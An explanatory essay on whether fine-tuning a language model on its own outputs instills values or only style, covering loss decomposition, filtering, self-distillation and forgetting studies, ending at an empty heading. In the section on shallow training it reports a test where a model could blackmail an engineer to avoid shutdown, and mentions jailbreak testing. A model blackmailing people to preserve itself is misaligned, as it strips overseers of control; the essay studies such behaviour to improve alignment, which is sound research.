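# Does training a model on its own outputs teach values only superficially?

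## What it means to train a model on its own text

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it on a vast body of writing, a stage called pretraining. In the next stage, post-training, they train it to behave as an assistant that follows instructions, answers honestly and refuses some requests. Post-training needs examples of good responses. People can write these, but developers now generate many of them with language models, often with the same model they are training.

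A model easily fits its own text because it already gives that text a high probability. That ease may mean the model had already learned what the text is meant to teach, in which case training on it changes little. If the text is meant to teach a value such as honesty, a developer could see the training run smoothly and still end up with a model that behaves in hard cases exactly as it did before.

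### Tokens, loss and fine-tuning

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. To generate text, a program draws one token from that distribution, appends it and repeats. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) call this sampling in their standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*. A developer can also use these probabilities to score text that somebody else wrote, by looking up the probability the model assigned to each token.

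Suppose a user asks whether it is all right to read a sister's diary, and the target text, the response the model is trained to reproduce, is "Ask her first". In this invented example, each word is one token, and the model gives "Ask" a probability of 0.25, then "her" 0.8, then "first" 0.625. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, about 0.69. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here 2, as if the model had been choosing between two equally likely tokens at each step. Text has low perplexity when the model gives its tokens high probabilities. The target "Seek her leave" gives the same advice, but if its tokens have probabilities of 0.02, 0.5 and 0.1, the loss rises to 2.3 and the perplexity to 10.

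Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its probabilities, to lower the loss on a fixed set of target texts. Developers usually calculate the loss only on the response; Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), for example, describes leaving out the prompt's tokens. Training therefore raises the probability of "Ask her first" after that question, and any other change in the model is a side effect. Those side effects may or may not include a greater respect for privacy, which the loss does not measure.

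Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, measured how much easier a model's own text is. They took a collection of questions with human-written answers, had several models answer the same questions, and computed the perplexity of each answer for two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The medians were:

| Who wrote the answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
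|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 1.32 | 1.21 |
| Other models of similar size | 2.60 | 2.11 |
| People | 7.04 | 5.44 |

The size of the gap is partly due to the set-up. Schaffelder and Gatt used sampling settings that favour probable tokens, which lowers the figures for machine-written text, and the human answers were on average about a third as long, which gave the models less context to predict from. There is little doubt about the direction of the gap, though. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports a similar comparison on 2,000 prompts, in which the starting models gave their own responses a higher probability than outside ones in all cases.

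### Where the target text comes from

Developers have several ways of getting text out of a model, and the results lie at different distances from what the model would have written if left alone. From nearest to farthest, the sources of target text are:

1. Fresh samples. The model answers a prompt and the developer trains on the answer as it stands.
2. Filtered samples. The model answers the same prompt several times and the developer keeps the best. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's team chose the winner with a reward model, a network that scores responses after training on human preferences.
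3. Samples written under an added prompt. The developer adds an instruction, such as a request to reason openly about ethics, collects the answer, and deletes the instruction before training.
4. Samples the model has revised, typically after criticising its own first attempt.
5. Another model's text. The smaller Llama 2 models, for instance, learned from the filtered answers of the largest one.
6. Human text.

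Whatever the model itself wrote, including filtered, prompted and revised samples, is own-model text. Text from people or from other models is foreign text.

The order is a rule of thumb. A filter that keeps one answer in a thousand could easily move the text further from a model's habits than a mild added prompt does, and a thorough revision might end up further away than a similar model's plain answer. Schaffelder and Gatt's figures cover only plain samples, other models' text and human text. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) also covers human text that a model had modified, and found that it was generally less surprising to that model than untouched human text, but more surprising than text the model wrote mostly unaided.

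Self-distillation is closely related to the added prompt. A model is trained to respond without some extra context as it would respond with it. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), the extra context is an expert's demonstration. The model acts as the teacher when it sees the demonstration and as the student when it doesn't. *A Brief Overview* (Cui, Li and Li, 2026) describes a version for mathematics in which the teacher sees the verified solution. Training reduces the KL divergence between the teacher's and student's output distributions, which measures how far one distribution is from the other. Both roles use the same weights, so anything new has to come from the context.

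The literature often calls a model's own text "on-policy", but usage varies. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a model produces responses, training raises or lowers their probability according to a score, and "policy" means the model's current way of responding. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term strictly, counting even replayed text from earlier versions of the same model as off-policy. Other work uses it more loosely. *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a research post from the AI company Thinking Machines, applies the term, in quotation marks, to a dataset that its researchers sampled once and then held fixed. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) uses "generic on-policy responses" for a fixed and filtered set.

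The distinction matters in practice. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found that text sampled once from the initial model was not enough to keep a model from losing other skills during fine-tuning, while resampling at the start of each pass through the data could reduce that loss substantially. After some updates, the model in training is no longer the model that wrote the samples. "On-policy" should therefore keep its strict meaning of text that the model generates as it currently stands, during training, with no added prompt. Under this definition, a fixed file of the model's own answers is off-policy.

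### What would count as learning a value

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. It describes good values as genuine care and ethical motivation, together with the practical wisdom to apply them, including in situations that rules fail to anticipate. Care is hard to observe in a neural network and choices are easier, so a workable definition is that a model has learned a value when it has acquired a disposition that shows in its choices across situations the training did not cover.

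In the diary example, a model may have learned only to answer "Ask her first" when someone asks about diaries. If it has learned to respect privacy, it will also leave an employee's personal letters alone when it works through an office inbox, although no training example mentioned inboxes. The risk is restyling, a change in wording, format or tone that leaves the model's choices in new situations unchanged. A restyled model might write warmly about the sister's feelings and then read the employee's letters.

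Researchers who call a trained behaviour shallow can mean any of three faults.

The behaviour may fail to carry over to new situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial dilemmas resembling a test in which a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues report that its blackmail rate on the test fell to nearly zero, but that it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from the training examples.

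A model that has learned values only superficially may stop acting on them when a user argues, flatters or disguises a request. Schaffelder and Gatt tested for this by combining harmful questions with known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards.

A little further training may also undo a trained behavior. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an assistant model, on internal company documents unrelated to following instructions. The model's score on an instruction-following test dropped from 85% to 45%.

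Fragility and narrowness need not occur together. Instruction following applies to almost any request, which makes it about as general as a trained behaviour gets, yet it still fell by nearly half. A narrow habit might withstand every jailbreak anyone tries within its range.

### How own-model text became common

In *Constitutional AI*, an influential early method from Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts that people had written to draw out harmful answers. One prompt asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended a made-up app. The researchers then had the model criticise its answer using a written principle. The model wrote that this was an invasion of privacy and possibly illegal, and its revised answer advised against it. They repeated the cycle with principles drawn at random, and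 fine-tuned a pretrained model on the final revisions. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of responses against the principles. These comparisons, mixed with human judgments of helpfulness, supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

Training a model on its own text appealed to developers partly because it saved human labour. Earlier methods used tens of thousands of human preference labels, whereas Bai and colleagues wrote roughly ten principles to cover harmlessness. Meta had similar reasons, and by 2024 most of its fine-tuning data for Llama 3 was model-generated. The developers typically sampled 10 to 30 answers to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. In later rounds they added system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation) to steer tone and format. They also generated more than 2.7 million programming examples, which cost less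 than human annotation and were not limited by the annotators' expertise.

In both projects, a pretrained model was trained on text from a model that had already been through some post-training. The text was therefore the model's "own" only in a loose sense, and it was probably less familiar to the pretrained model than text sampled directly from that model would have been.

The practice has since become more central to character training. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, published in January 2026, Claude uses the constitution to produce several kinds of training data: documents about the constitution, conversations where it might be relevant, responses in line with its values, and rankings of possible responses. In one such procedure, described by Kutasov and colleagues, Claude drafts a scenario in which a user wants advice on a difficult problem, improves the draft,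 answers with an added prompt, and then rewrites the answer using the relevant part of the constitution. The stated aim is good judgment across novel situations, which is what learning a value means in the demanding sense.

### The worry and the opposite view

Fine-tuning changes a model most where the target text is improbable, so text the model already finds probable changes it little. For fresh, unfiltered samples from the model itself, the average change is zero, because the samples come from the same distribution that the training is trying to match. Individual updates are still noisy, and this noise can damage the model. When Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own unfiltered answers, its instruction following got worse at every practical learning rate. Meta's team found that training the largest Llama 3 model on its own generated programming data was "not helpful" and could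 even degrade performance. The data became useful once the team ran the programs and returned the errors to the model for correction, which added information from outside the model.

Ethics offers no such check. The usual substitute is a judge that is also a language model, often one related to the learner and with the same blind spots. Kutasov and colleagues filtered Claude's answers with the preference model (essentially a reward model) that they used in other training, and got worse results than with a simpler filter. They attributed this to the preference model having, like Claude at the time, a poor sense of appropriate behaviour in those scenarios. If this is the general case, training a model on its own text repeats behaviour it already had, including its mistakes, and the low loss makes this look like progress.

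People who take the opposite view argue that a pretrained model has read many examples of both decent and indecent conduct and can write either, so training only has to change which it produces by default. The superficial alignment hypothesis goes further and holds that alignment training mainly selects a format and style for abilities learned in pretraining. The choice between decent and indecent conduct may depend on a few words in each response, so the average loss over hundreds of tokens could be tiny even when behaviour changes a lot. Filters, added prompts and revisions are all ways to select responses in which those few words are right.

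On this view, text from another writer is more likely than the model's own to change its style, because much of the training goes into matching that writer's vocabulary. The higher loss on "Seek her leave" did not make the advice any better. Thinking Machines cites earlier research in which models that imitated another model picked up its style and confidence but not necessarily its accuracy. There is also direct evidence that training on a model's own text can change more than its wording. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on chats that Claude had written and revised, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. Misconduct nearly disappeared in tests where the model itself faced the dilemma and could act on it. Askell and colleagues say that training even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on the model's understanding of who it is, though they offer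 this partly as a warning, since a badly chosen rule would have broad effects too.

Much of the disagreement depends on a distinction that Zhao and colleagues draw between making a behaviour reachable and improving behaviour that is already reachable. If a model acts well one time in twenty, sampling and filtering will find those cases, and training on them can make good behaviour the norm. If it almost never acts well, the examples have to come from another source. Adding a prompt or a round of revision makes the distinction less clear, because it can draw out behaviour that plain sampling would hardly ever produce. The answer may also differ from value to value, since human writing has many examples of honest people but few precedents for an AI system that accepts its own shutdown.

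## What a low training loss does and does not measure

The loss combines how unpredictable the target text is in itself with how far the model is from whatever produced it. Training can reduce only the distance, so a developer has to separate the two to know what a low loss means.

### The two parts of the loss

Suppose a source produces each possible response y to a prompt with probability q(y). The source could be a person, another model or the model itself. The model in training gives the same response probability p(y). Added up over a whole response instead of averaged over its tokens, the expected loss is

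Σ q(y) · [−log p(y)]

Since −log p(y) equals −log q(y) + log [q(y)/p(y)], the sum splits into

expected loss = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

H(q) is the entropy of the source, the average of −log q(y). It measures how much the source varies, and even a perfect copy of the source would have this much loss. KL(q‖p), or "the gap" for short, is the KL divergence from source to model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines it as Σ q(y) log [q(y)/p(y)]. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, both quantities are in nats.

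In the diary example, suppose a source answers "Ask her first" half the time and "Leave it alone" the other half. Its entropy is 0.69 nats. If the model gives these answers probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, its expected loss is 1.61 nats, which is 0.92 above the entropy. Perfect training would remove that gap and reduce the loss to 0.69 nats.

The training loss on a fixed file can fall below the entropy of the source that produced the responses. Such a file often has a single response per prompt, and a model that goes through it several times can memorise those responses. The loss on fresh responses from the same source does not fall below that entropy.

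*Sparse but Critical* (2026) proves that the gap for a whole response is also the sum of the expected gaps at each token position. A large total can come from hundreds of slight differences in word choice or from a large difference at a single word.

For the smaller Llama model, the perplexities that Schaffelder and Gatt measured correspond to losses of 1.95 nats per token on human answers and 0.28 on the model's own. Some of that difference is probably entropy, because people may well vary more in what they write than a model does under settings that favour probable tokens. Nobody can calculate the split between entropy and the rest, because we can't look up the probability that a person would have written a given sentence. For text that a model wrote under an added prompt, we can easily calculate the split by scoring the text with and without the prompt and averaging the difference.

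### Why a model's own samples teach nothing on average

When a model trains on its own outputs, there is no gap between its distribution and the source's, so the whole loss is entropy. The loss starts low and can fall further only through memorisation.

For each possible next token, the model computes a score called a logit. It converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The loss at one position is the negative logarithm of the target token's probability, which equals the logarithm of that sum minus the target's logit. The gradient of the loss is the target's probability minus one with respect to the target's logit, and the token's own probability with respect to any other token's logit. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the target's logit and lowers all the others.

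If the model already gives the target token a probability of 0.98, the gradient on that token's logit is −0.02. At a probability of 0.05, it is −0.95, almost 48 times as large. Text that a model predicts well consists mostly of high-probability tokens, so training on it barely moves the logits. The size of the gradient does not depend on why a token was improbable. "Seek", in "Seek her leave", had a probability of 0.02, so it gets a gradient of −0.98 just because of its wording.

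When the model draws its own tokens, these pushes cancel. It draws a token with probability 0.98 about 98 times in 100, and each draw pushes that token's logit up by 0.02 units. In the other two draws some other token is the target, and the logit goes down by 0.98. Both totals are 1.96. The same holds for every weight in the network, because

Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The probabilities sum to one for any weights, so the gradient of their sum is zero. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, gives this proof and concludes that training on unaltered samples provides no useful signal. This holds whether or not the samples are good. If a model lies in a fifth of its answers, about a fifth of its samples will contain lies, and the average update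 does not change that proportion.

*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) tested the prediction over successive rounds of self-training. Under a standard recipe, the model's entropy on its own training answers fell steadily. That recipe departs from the theory by training on the answers twice and by excluding the least likely tokens during sampling. With exact sampling and a single pass, the entropy stayed flat, at 0.292 nats in the first round and 0.296 in the last.

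Any intended lesson must therefore come from what somebody did to the samples, whether by selection, an added prompt or revision.

### How far a filter moves the target

Selection is the easiest of these to analyse. Suppose a developer keeps only the responses that have some property A, such as honesty, and let P(A) be the share of the model's responses that have it. The new target gives every other response a probability of zero. The responses that pass keep their relative probabilities but now have to sum to one, so

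q(y) = p(y) / P(A)

For each of them q(y)/p(y) is the same number, 1/P(A), and the average of its logarithm is

KL(q‖p) = −log P(A)

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) use this target to train a model to write mathematical proofs, where A means that a proof-checking program accepts the proof. They point out that this target is the closest to the original model of all distributions that always pass the check. Ordinary fine-tuning on the accepted samples reduces the gap between the model and this target.

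Filtering moves the target by 0.25 nats if 78% of the model's responses already pass, and by 3.9 nats if only 2% pass. These figures are for a whole response, regardless of its length. At a 2% pass rate, the developer has to draw 50 responses on average to get one that passes. Meta's procedure for Llama 3, which kept the best of 10 to 30 answers, can move the target by at most log 30, or 3.4 nats, however good the reward model is. This is because choosing the best of 30 multiplies the probability of any given response by at most 30.

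In a hypothetical comparison, a 400-token response has an entropy of 0.6 nats per token, or 240 nats in total, and a human answer of the same length has a gap of 200 nats.

| Target text | Gap for the whole response (nats) | Gap per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's unaltered samples | 0 | 0 |
| Samples filtered at a 78% pass rate | 0.25 | 0.0006 |
| Samples filtered at a 2% pass rate | 3.9 | 0.01 |
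| Human text | 200 | 0.5 |

With the stricter filter, a model that failed 98% of the time could learn never to fail on these prompts, and its loss would fall by about 0.01 nats per token. A developer watching a loss of around 0.6 would probably not notice, because the loss likely varies more than that between batches. The filter might not even raise the initial loss, since the responses that pass may be shorter or more uniform than the rest and so have lower entropy.

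The human text has a gap about fifty times as large, but there need not be fifty times as much in it about honesty. For any source whose responses all have property A, the gap divides exactly:

KL(q‖p) = −log P(A) + KL(q‖p_A)

Here p_A is the model's own distribution after filtering for A. If all the human answers are honest but only 2% of the model's are, honesty accounts for 3.9 of the 200 nats. The remaining 196 come from other differences between the human's honest answers and the model's honest answers. Much of that may be wording, but some could be better reasons or facts the model lacks, and this calculation doesn't separate them.

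The formula also measures only how rare A is in the model's output, which has no fixed relation to how much A matters. If 2% of a model's responses contain no bullet points, filtering for those responses moves the target by 3.9 nats too. The size of the loss therefore doesn't show how much of what the model is taught concerns values. Even a small gap can matter a lot if it is concentrated in the first words of a response, which often account for much of the difference.

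Even closing the gap completely settles only what the model does on prompts like those in the training set.

### Prompts, revisions and sampling settings

When a developer adds a prompt and then deletes it, the gap is the divergence between the model's responses with and without the prompt. It will be small if the prompt asks for something the model already does. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) describes this for self-distillation. If the student already solves a problem reliably without the extra context, the teacher's predictions are nearly the same, so the example takes compute to produce but adds little. The method therefore discards problems on which all the student's attempts match the accepted answer. An instruction to be honest would presumably also do little on questions that a model already answers honestly.

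A prompt can also produce a large difference in loss that has nothing to do with values. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes models that were told to talk like a pirate while answering ordinary requests, then trained on those answers without the instruction. The training did little or no damage to their abilities, except on IFEval, an instruction-following test that penalises some features of pirate talk. It taught the models almost nothing but style, yet the loss on the pirate answers, calculated without the prompt, would have been higher than the loss on the models' ordinary answers.

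The same post gives a more general reason not to infer much from the size of the loss. When models were trained on text from other models, the perplexity of that text only weakly predicted how much ability they lost. Training on lists of three-digit numbers did much less harm to ability than training on chat responses, even though the lists had higher perplexity.

Revision has no formula as simple as the one for selection, because the reviser can change anything, but the division of the gap still gives a minimum. If every revised response has property A, the gap is at least −log P(A), and any excess comes from other changes. For example, a rewrite that removes a lie may also make the answer longer and more polite, and the model will be trained on all of these changes. Filtering reaches the minimum, so it teaches a property with the smallest possible gap, as long as the model produces the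 property often enough to be sampled.

Sampling settings can also change the target, often unintentionally. Developers commonly use top-p sampling, which at each step keeps only the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 95%. At that threshold, it removes at most 5% of the probability at any position, a gap of up to 0.051 nats. Over 400 tokens, the gap could reach 20 nats, about five times the gap from the filter that only 2% of responses pass.

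Zhang and colleagues trained a model on its own outputs, with the sampling settings as the only source of training signal. They had Qwen3-30B-Instruct write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, and removed only empty answers and one-line stubs, without checking whether the programs worked. They sampled at a temperature of 1.6, which makes unlikely tokens more likely than usual, and used truncation to exclude the least likely ones. After fine-tuning on these solutions, the model solved 55.3% of the problems in LiveCodeBench v6, a coding test, on the first attempt, up from 42.4%. Adjusting the original model's temperature at test time got it no higher than 43.5%.

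Their explanation is that a program has some positions where only one token is right and others where several approaches would work. Truncation removes stray errors at the first kind of position, while the raised temperature preserves the alternatives at the second. Every token that truncation removes has a target probability of zero, so each update lowers its logit in proportion to the token's current probability.

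In a further trial, they raised the temperature to 2.0 and sampled without truncation. About 62% of the outputs contained no usable code, and some turned into multilingual gibberish halfway through. Fine-tuning on this material still raised the score to 48.1%, provided that they applied truncation when testing the model. The gain can hardly have come from imitating correct programs. The model improved by training on its own text, without any outside information about which answers were right.

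Expecting the same for values would be risky. Truncation removes unlikely tokens, which are often mistakes in a program, but an honest reply to an awkward question may begin with an unlikely word. Outside competitive programming, the larger models kept their abilities fairly well, but Llama-3.1-8B's score on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 4.7% to 0.3%.

### What happened with unaltered samples

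A model can change even when its average update is zero. In October 2025, Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own answers to prompts from Tulu 3, a broad collection of chat and instruction-following data. It sampled the answers at a temperature of 1.0 and did not modify them, so their distribution matched the model's. The model still got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each update). When the learning rate declined steadily to zero, the model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, eventually stopped falling but did not recover.

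Thinking Machines suggests a possible explanation: the gap is zero only in expectation, and every finite batch differs a little from the full distribution. A token with probability 0.98 should be missing from two draws in 100 on average, but in a particular batch it may be missing from four, and training then lowers its logit. As these updates add up, training on the fixed samples becomes increasingly off-policy, and errors accumulate over long responses as they do with foreign text.

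Theoretical work suggests that noise alone can change a model. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) analyses a model trained on fresh samples from itself at every step. The gradient has a mean of zero but a variance above zero, and the resulting random movement lowers the model's expected entropy. For example, a choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.693 nats. If noise is equally likely to shift the probabilities to 60/40 or 40/60, each token's average probability stays at 50%, but the entropy falls to 0.673 nats in both cases. A single step can raise the entropy if the model happens to draw improbable samples, but the expected change over many steps is downward. Degradation over repeated rounds of training could start this way.

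The claim that a fixed dataset makes matters worse is harder to accept as it stands, because training on the model's old samples pushes it back towards the original model once it has drifted. The average gradient on those samples is then no longer zero. At a given position, the average gradient on a token's logit is the token's current probability minus its original one, so training pushes down a token that has become too likely. Thinking Machines relied on this effect in a different experiment, mixing Qwen3-8B's own chat answers into training on company documents to preserve the model's original behaviour.

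Training on a fixed file of a model's own samples should therefore help keep the model close to its original behaviour, as well as add noise. The damage would depend on the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes through the data. A declining learning rate stopped the score from falling, which fits this view. But the file limits drift only on text like its own, so behaviour elsewhere could still change. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* contains a hint of this, since the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions moved even in the run where entropy on the training answers stayed flat.

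*Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, the LessWrong post, challenges noise as a general explanation for lost abilities. It describes training a model on an even mixture of examples labeled mode A, for the model's own style of answer, and mode B, for another model's. If fine-tuning had simply added noise to the weights, performance should have suffered under both labels, but it suffered only under mode B. This is indirect evidence about Qwen3-32B, since the damage in the post came from training on another model's text.

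However, *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) found a result similar to Thinking Machines'. Qwen3-4B did worse on two versions of LiveCodeBench after training on its own unfiltered programming answers, but better after training on answers that had passed repeated checks by a judge model. Zhang and colleagues also trained a closely related model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on its own unchecked answers, but its score on the later version rose from 34.0% to 41.5%. They had chosen the sampling temperature and truncation for this training and adjusted the test settings to match, which may explain much of the difference. The prompts and the amount of training could also have contributed.

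## Speed, stability and forgetting compared

Developers who train a model on text similar to what it already produces may expect it to learn faster, to end up better at the task, or to lose less of what it could already do. These are separate claims, and evidence for one may be only weak evidence for the others. For instance, a model that training leaves unchanged keeps all its earlier abilities but doesn't get better at the task.

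### Better results on the task

Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small assistant model, on 1,000 school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K collection. The model solved 41.3% of the test problems before fine-tuning, 43.4% after fine-tuning on human solutions, and 59.7% after fine-tuning on GPT-4's solutions to the same problems.

GPT-4's solutions are model-written, but Mistral didn't write them. GPT-4 was also much better at mathematics and tended to explain more. The extra detail probably explains little, since longer step-by-step solutions from GPT-4 gave a slightly lower score, 57.4%. To isolate the effect of wording, the researchers had GPT-4 paraphrase its answers and sorted the versions by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to Mistral. Mistral scored 60.0% after training on the low-perplexity versions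 (2.2) and 54.7% after training on the high-perplexity ones (5.6). If the human solutions had about the same perplexity as the second set, wording would explain roughly a third of the advantage of GPT-4's solutions over the human ones.

In another experiment, the researchers used Mistral instead of GPT-4 to rewrite the human solutions. They showed it two of its own correct answers next to the human ones and asked it to rewrite the other human solutions in the same style. They kept the rewrites with the right final answer, 73.7% of them for arithmetic. For comparison, they also trained Mistral on correct answers it had found by itself in up to five attempts. The table gives Mistral's scores on arithmetic and on a set of commonsense questions after each kind of training.

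| Training text | Arithmetic | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 50.4% |
| Human solutions | 43.4% | 68.0% |
| Mistral's own correct answers | 44.9% | 58.6% |
| Human solutions that Mistral rewrote | 51.0% | 69.0% |
| GPT-4's solutions | 59.7% | 72.2% |

The rewrites beat the human originals on arithmetic despite being fewer, which is good evidence that familiar wording helps. Mistral's unaided answers did much worse than the rewrites on both tests. When Ren and colleagues read the commonsense answers, they found that many had reached the right option by unsound reasoning. These answers passed the filter because it checked only the option. A filter for ethical conduct that checks only the final decision could easily let through unsound reasoning in the same way.

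A text's familiarity to the model doesn't reliably predict how well it works as training data either. In another trial, GPT-4 corrected the errors in Mistral's own answers and changed as little else as possible. The corrected answers were more familiar to Mistral than GPT-4's own solutions, with an average perplexity of 2.5 against 3.8 over five datasets, but training on the corrected answers led to a lower arithmetic score, 56.2%.

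The same experiments showed a difference in forgetting. Training Mistral on human solutions to algebra problems lowered its arithmetic score from 41.3% to 26.4%, whereas training it on GPT-4's solutions to those problems raised the score to 55.3%.

### Training without the unlikely tokens

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, asked whether the benefit comes from the model having written the text or only from the lack of surprising tokens. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on programming exercises. Training on human solutions lowered its scores on other tests by an average of 35% relative to the original scores, and slightly lowered its programming score. They also sampled 32 answers to each exercise from the model itself and filtered them for correctness. Training on these answers raised the other scores by 3% and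 the programming score by 1.6%.

They then went back to the human solutions and excluded from the loss every token with a perplexity above 2.5, meaning a probability below 0.4. This removed about a fifth to a quarter of the tokens. The programming score rose by 3.2%, and the other scores now stayed the same. On competition mathematics, the score rose by 6.4% with the masked human solutions and by 9.6% with the model's own answers, but fell by 17.8% with the complete human solutions.

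Human text can therefore give most of the protection, as long as the model is never trained on the unlikely parts. In a mathematical solution, those parts may be mostly phrasing. In the diary example, "Ask" had a probability of 0.25, so this method would drop it and train the model only on "her first", which it would probably have written anyway. The method could therefore remove the word that a lesson in values depends on.

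*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) found a similar pattern in models that handle images as well as text. Training on GPT-4o's reasoning steadily raised the models' perplexity on sentences expressing their earlier knowledge, meaning they assigned those sentences lower probability. When the models trained on self-generated reasoning instead, perplexity on those sentences stayed low or fell.

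### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) proposed as a general rule that the further training moves a model from its starting point on the new task, the more it forgets elsewhere. They measured this distance as the KL divergence from the starting model to the trained one, averaged over prompts from the new task.

They compared SFT with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which each answer's score is compared with the average for several answers to the same prompt. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a separate model on a robot task. They ran each method dozens of times with different settings to compare models that had become equally good at the new task. The language model's scores on six general benchmarks hardly changed with GRPO but fell with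 SFT, most steeply after training on mathematics.

To test the rule, the researchers used a network small enough to train to completion. It first learned to classify pictures of digits and clothes, then trained only on telling even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as correct for a picture of an even digit, so the network could answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 when shown a 4. SFT taught it one arbitrary way of choosing among these answers, while reinforcement learning rewarded them all equally. The researchers then tested how well it still recognised clothes. Results from both methods fell on a single curve, and a quadratic function of the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%. For the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

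Because the network was small, the researchers could also calculate which of the always-correct labellings was closest to its existing answers. When they used that labelling for SFT, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Training on fixed text can therefore cause little forgetting if it requires little change in the model's answers.

Unlike SFT, GRPO trains on samples from the current model and learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. To find out which difference matters, Shenfeld and colleagues trained on the chemistry questions with four methods that cover every combination of the two.

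| Source of the answers | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Outside text, fixed in advance | SFT | SimPO |

The two methods in the top row reached the same accuracy as the others with much less divergence, and preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. Training on wrong answers as well made little difference. 1–0 Reinforce is filtering, repeated with fresh samples at every step. As the filter calculation showed, of all the distributions that always pass the check, the filtered one is closest to the model. A solution from outside the model may be just as correct but far from it. Shenfeld and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that this kind of reinforcement learning ends at the perfect solution nearest to the starting model.

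They offer no account of why distance on one task should damage performance on another, and they tested only small and medium-sized models.

### Fresh samples and old ones

Chen and colleagues found that training on filtered samples from the starting model caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, although both require little change to the model. This suggests that distance from the starting model isn't all that matters. They had each starting model answer every prompt five times, kept the correct answers and trained the model on them for two passes. For outside text, they used correct answers from the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows how many percentage points Llama 3.2 1B then lost, on average, on tasks it was not training for.

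| Training method | Instruction following | General knowledge | Arithmetic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the larger model's answers | 26.2 | 28.9 | 24.2 |
| SFT on the starting model's answers | 6.9 | 34.6 | 25.3 |
| GRPO | 1.6 | 0.3 | −0.6 |

Training on a model's own text caused far less forgetting than training on outside text when the task was instruction following, but slightly more on the other two tasks. For instruction following and general knowledge, the researchers then had two Qwen models produce new answers at the start of each training pass, and continued until the models did about as well on the task as models trained on outside text. There was little or no forgetting. SFT on answers a model had produced during a GRPO run also caused much less forgetting than ordinary SFT.

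Llama 3.2 1B diverged much further from its starting point after SFT on its own filtered instruction-following answers (52.4) than after GRPO (2.6), even though the filtered answers were close to the starting model. A likely reason is that training on at most five answers per prompt teaches the model to prefer those answers and give very low probability to the many others it used to give. The divergence measure penalises this heavily. Low loss on the training text therefore doesn't guarantee that the model has changed little.

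A smaller learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model still underperformed on the task after ten passes. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) also found that low learning rates reduce forgetting but require many more training steps. Self-generated text worked as well as the original pretraining data when mixed with new material to preserve old behaviour.

Chen and colleagues' results also weaken the rule that a model forgets more the further it diverges from its starting point. Across their models, methods and tasks, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a linear fit would explain only about 27% of the variation in forgetting. In some cases, the model that had diverged less forgot more.

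Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, object that earlier studies chose tasks that were too easy to retain. One study used datasets two to seven years older than the model, which may have seen similar material in pretraining. Luo and Wang's team trained vision-language models on five recent tasks in sequence, including navigation and financial charts, and found severe forgetting with reinforcement learning too. They also prove that a model's divergence on an old task's prompts limits how much performance it can lose on that task. Divergence on the new task is a fair substitute only if the two sets of prompts are similar. In their experiments, penalizing divergence on the new task failed to prevent forgetting and made the model learn less.

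### Learning from a demonstration

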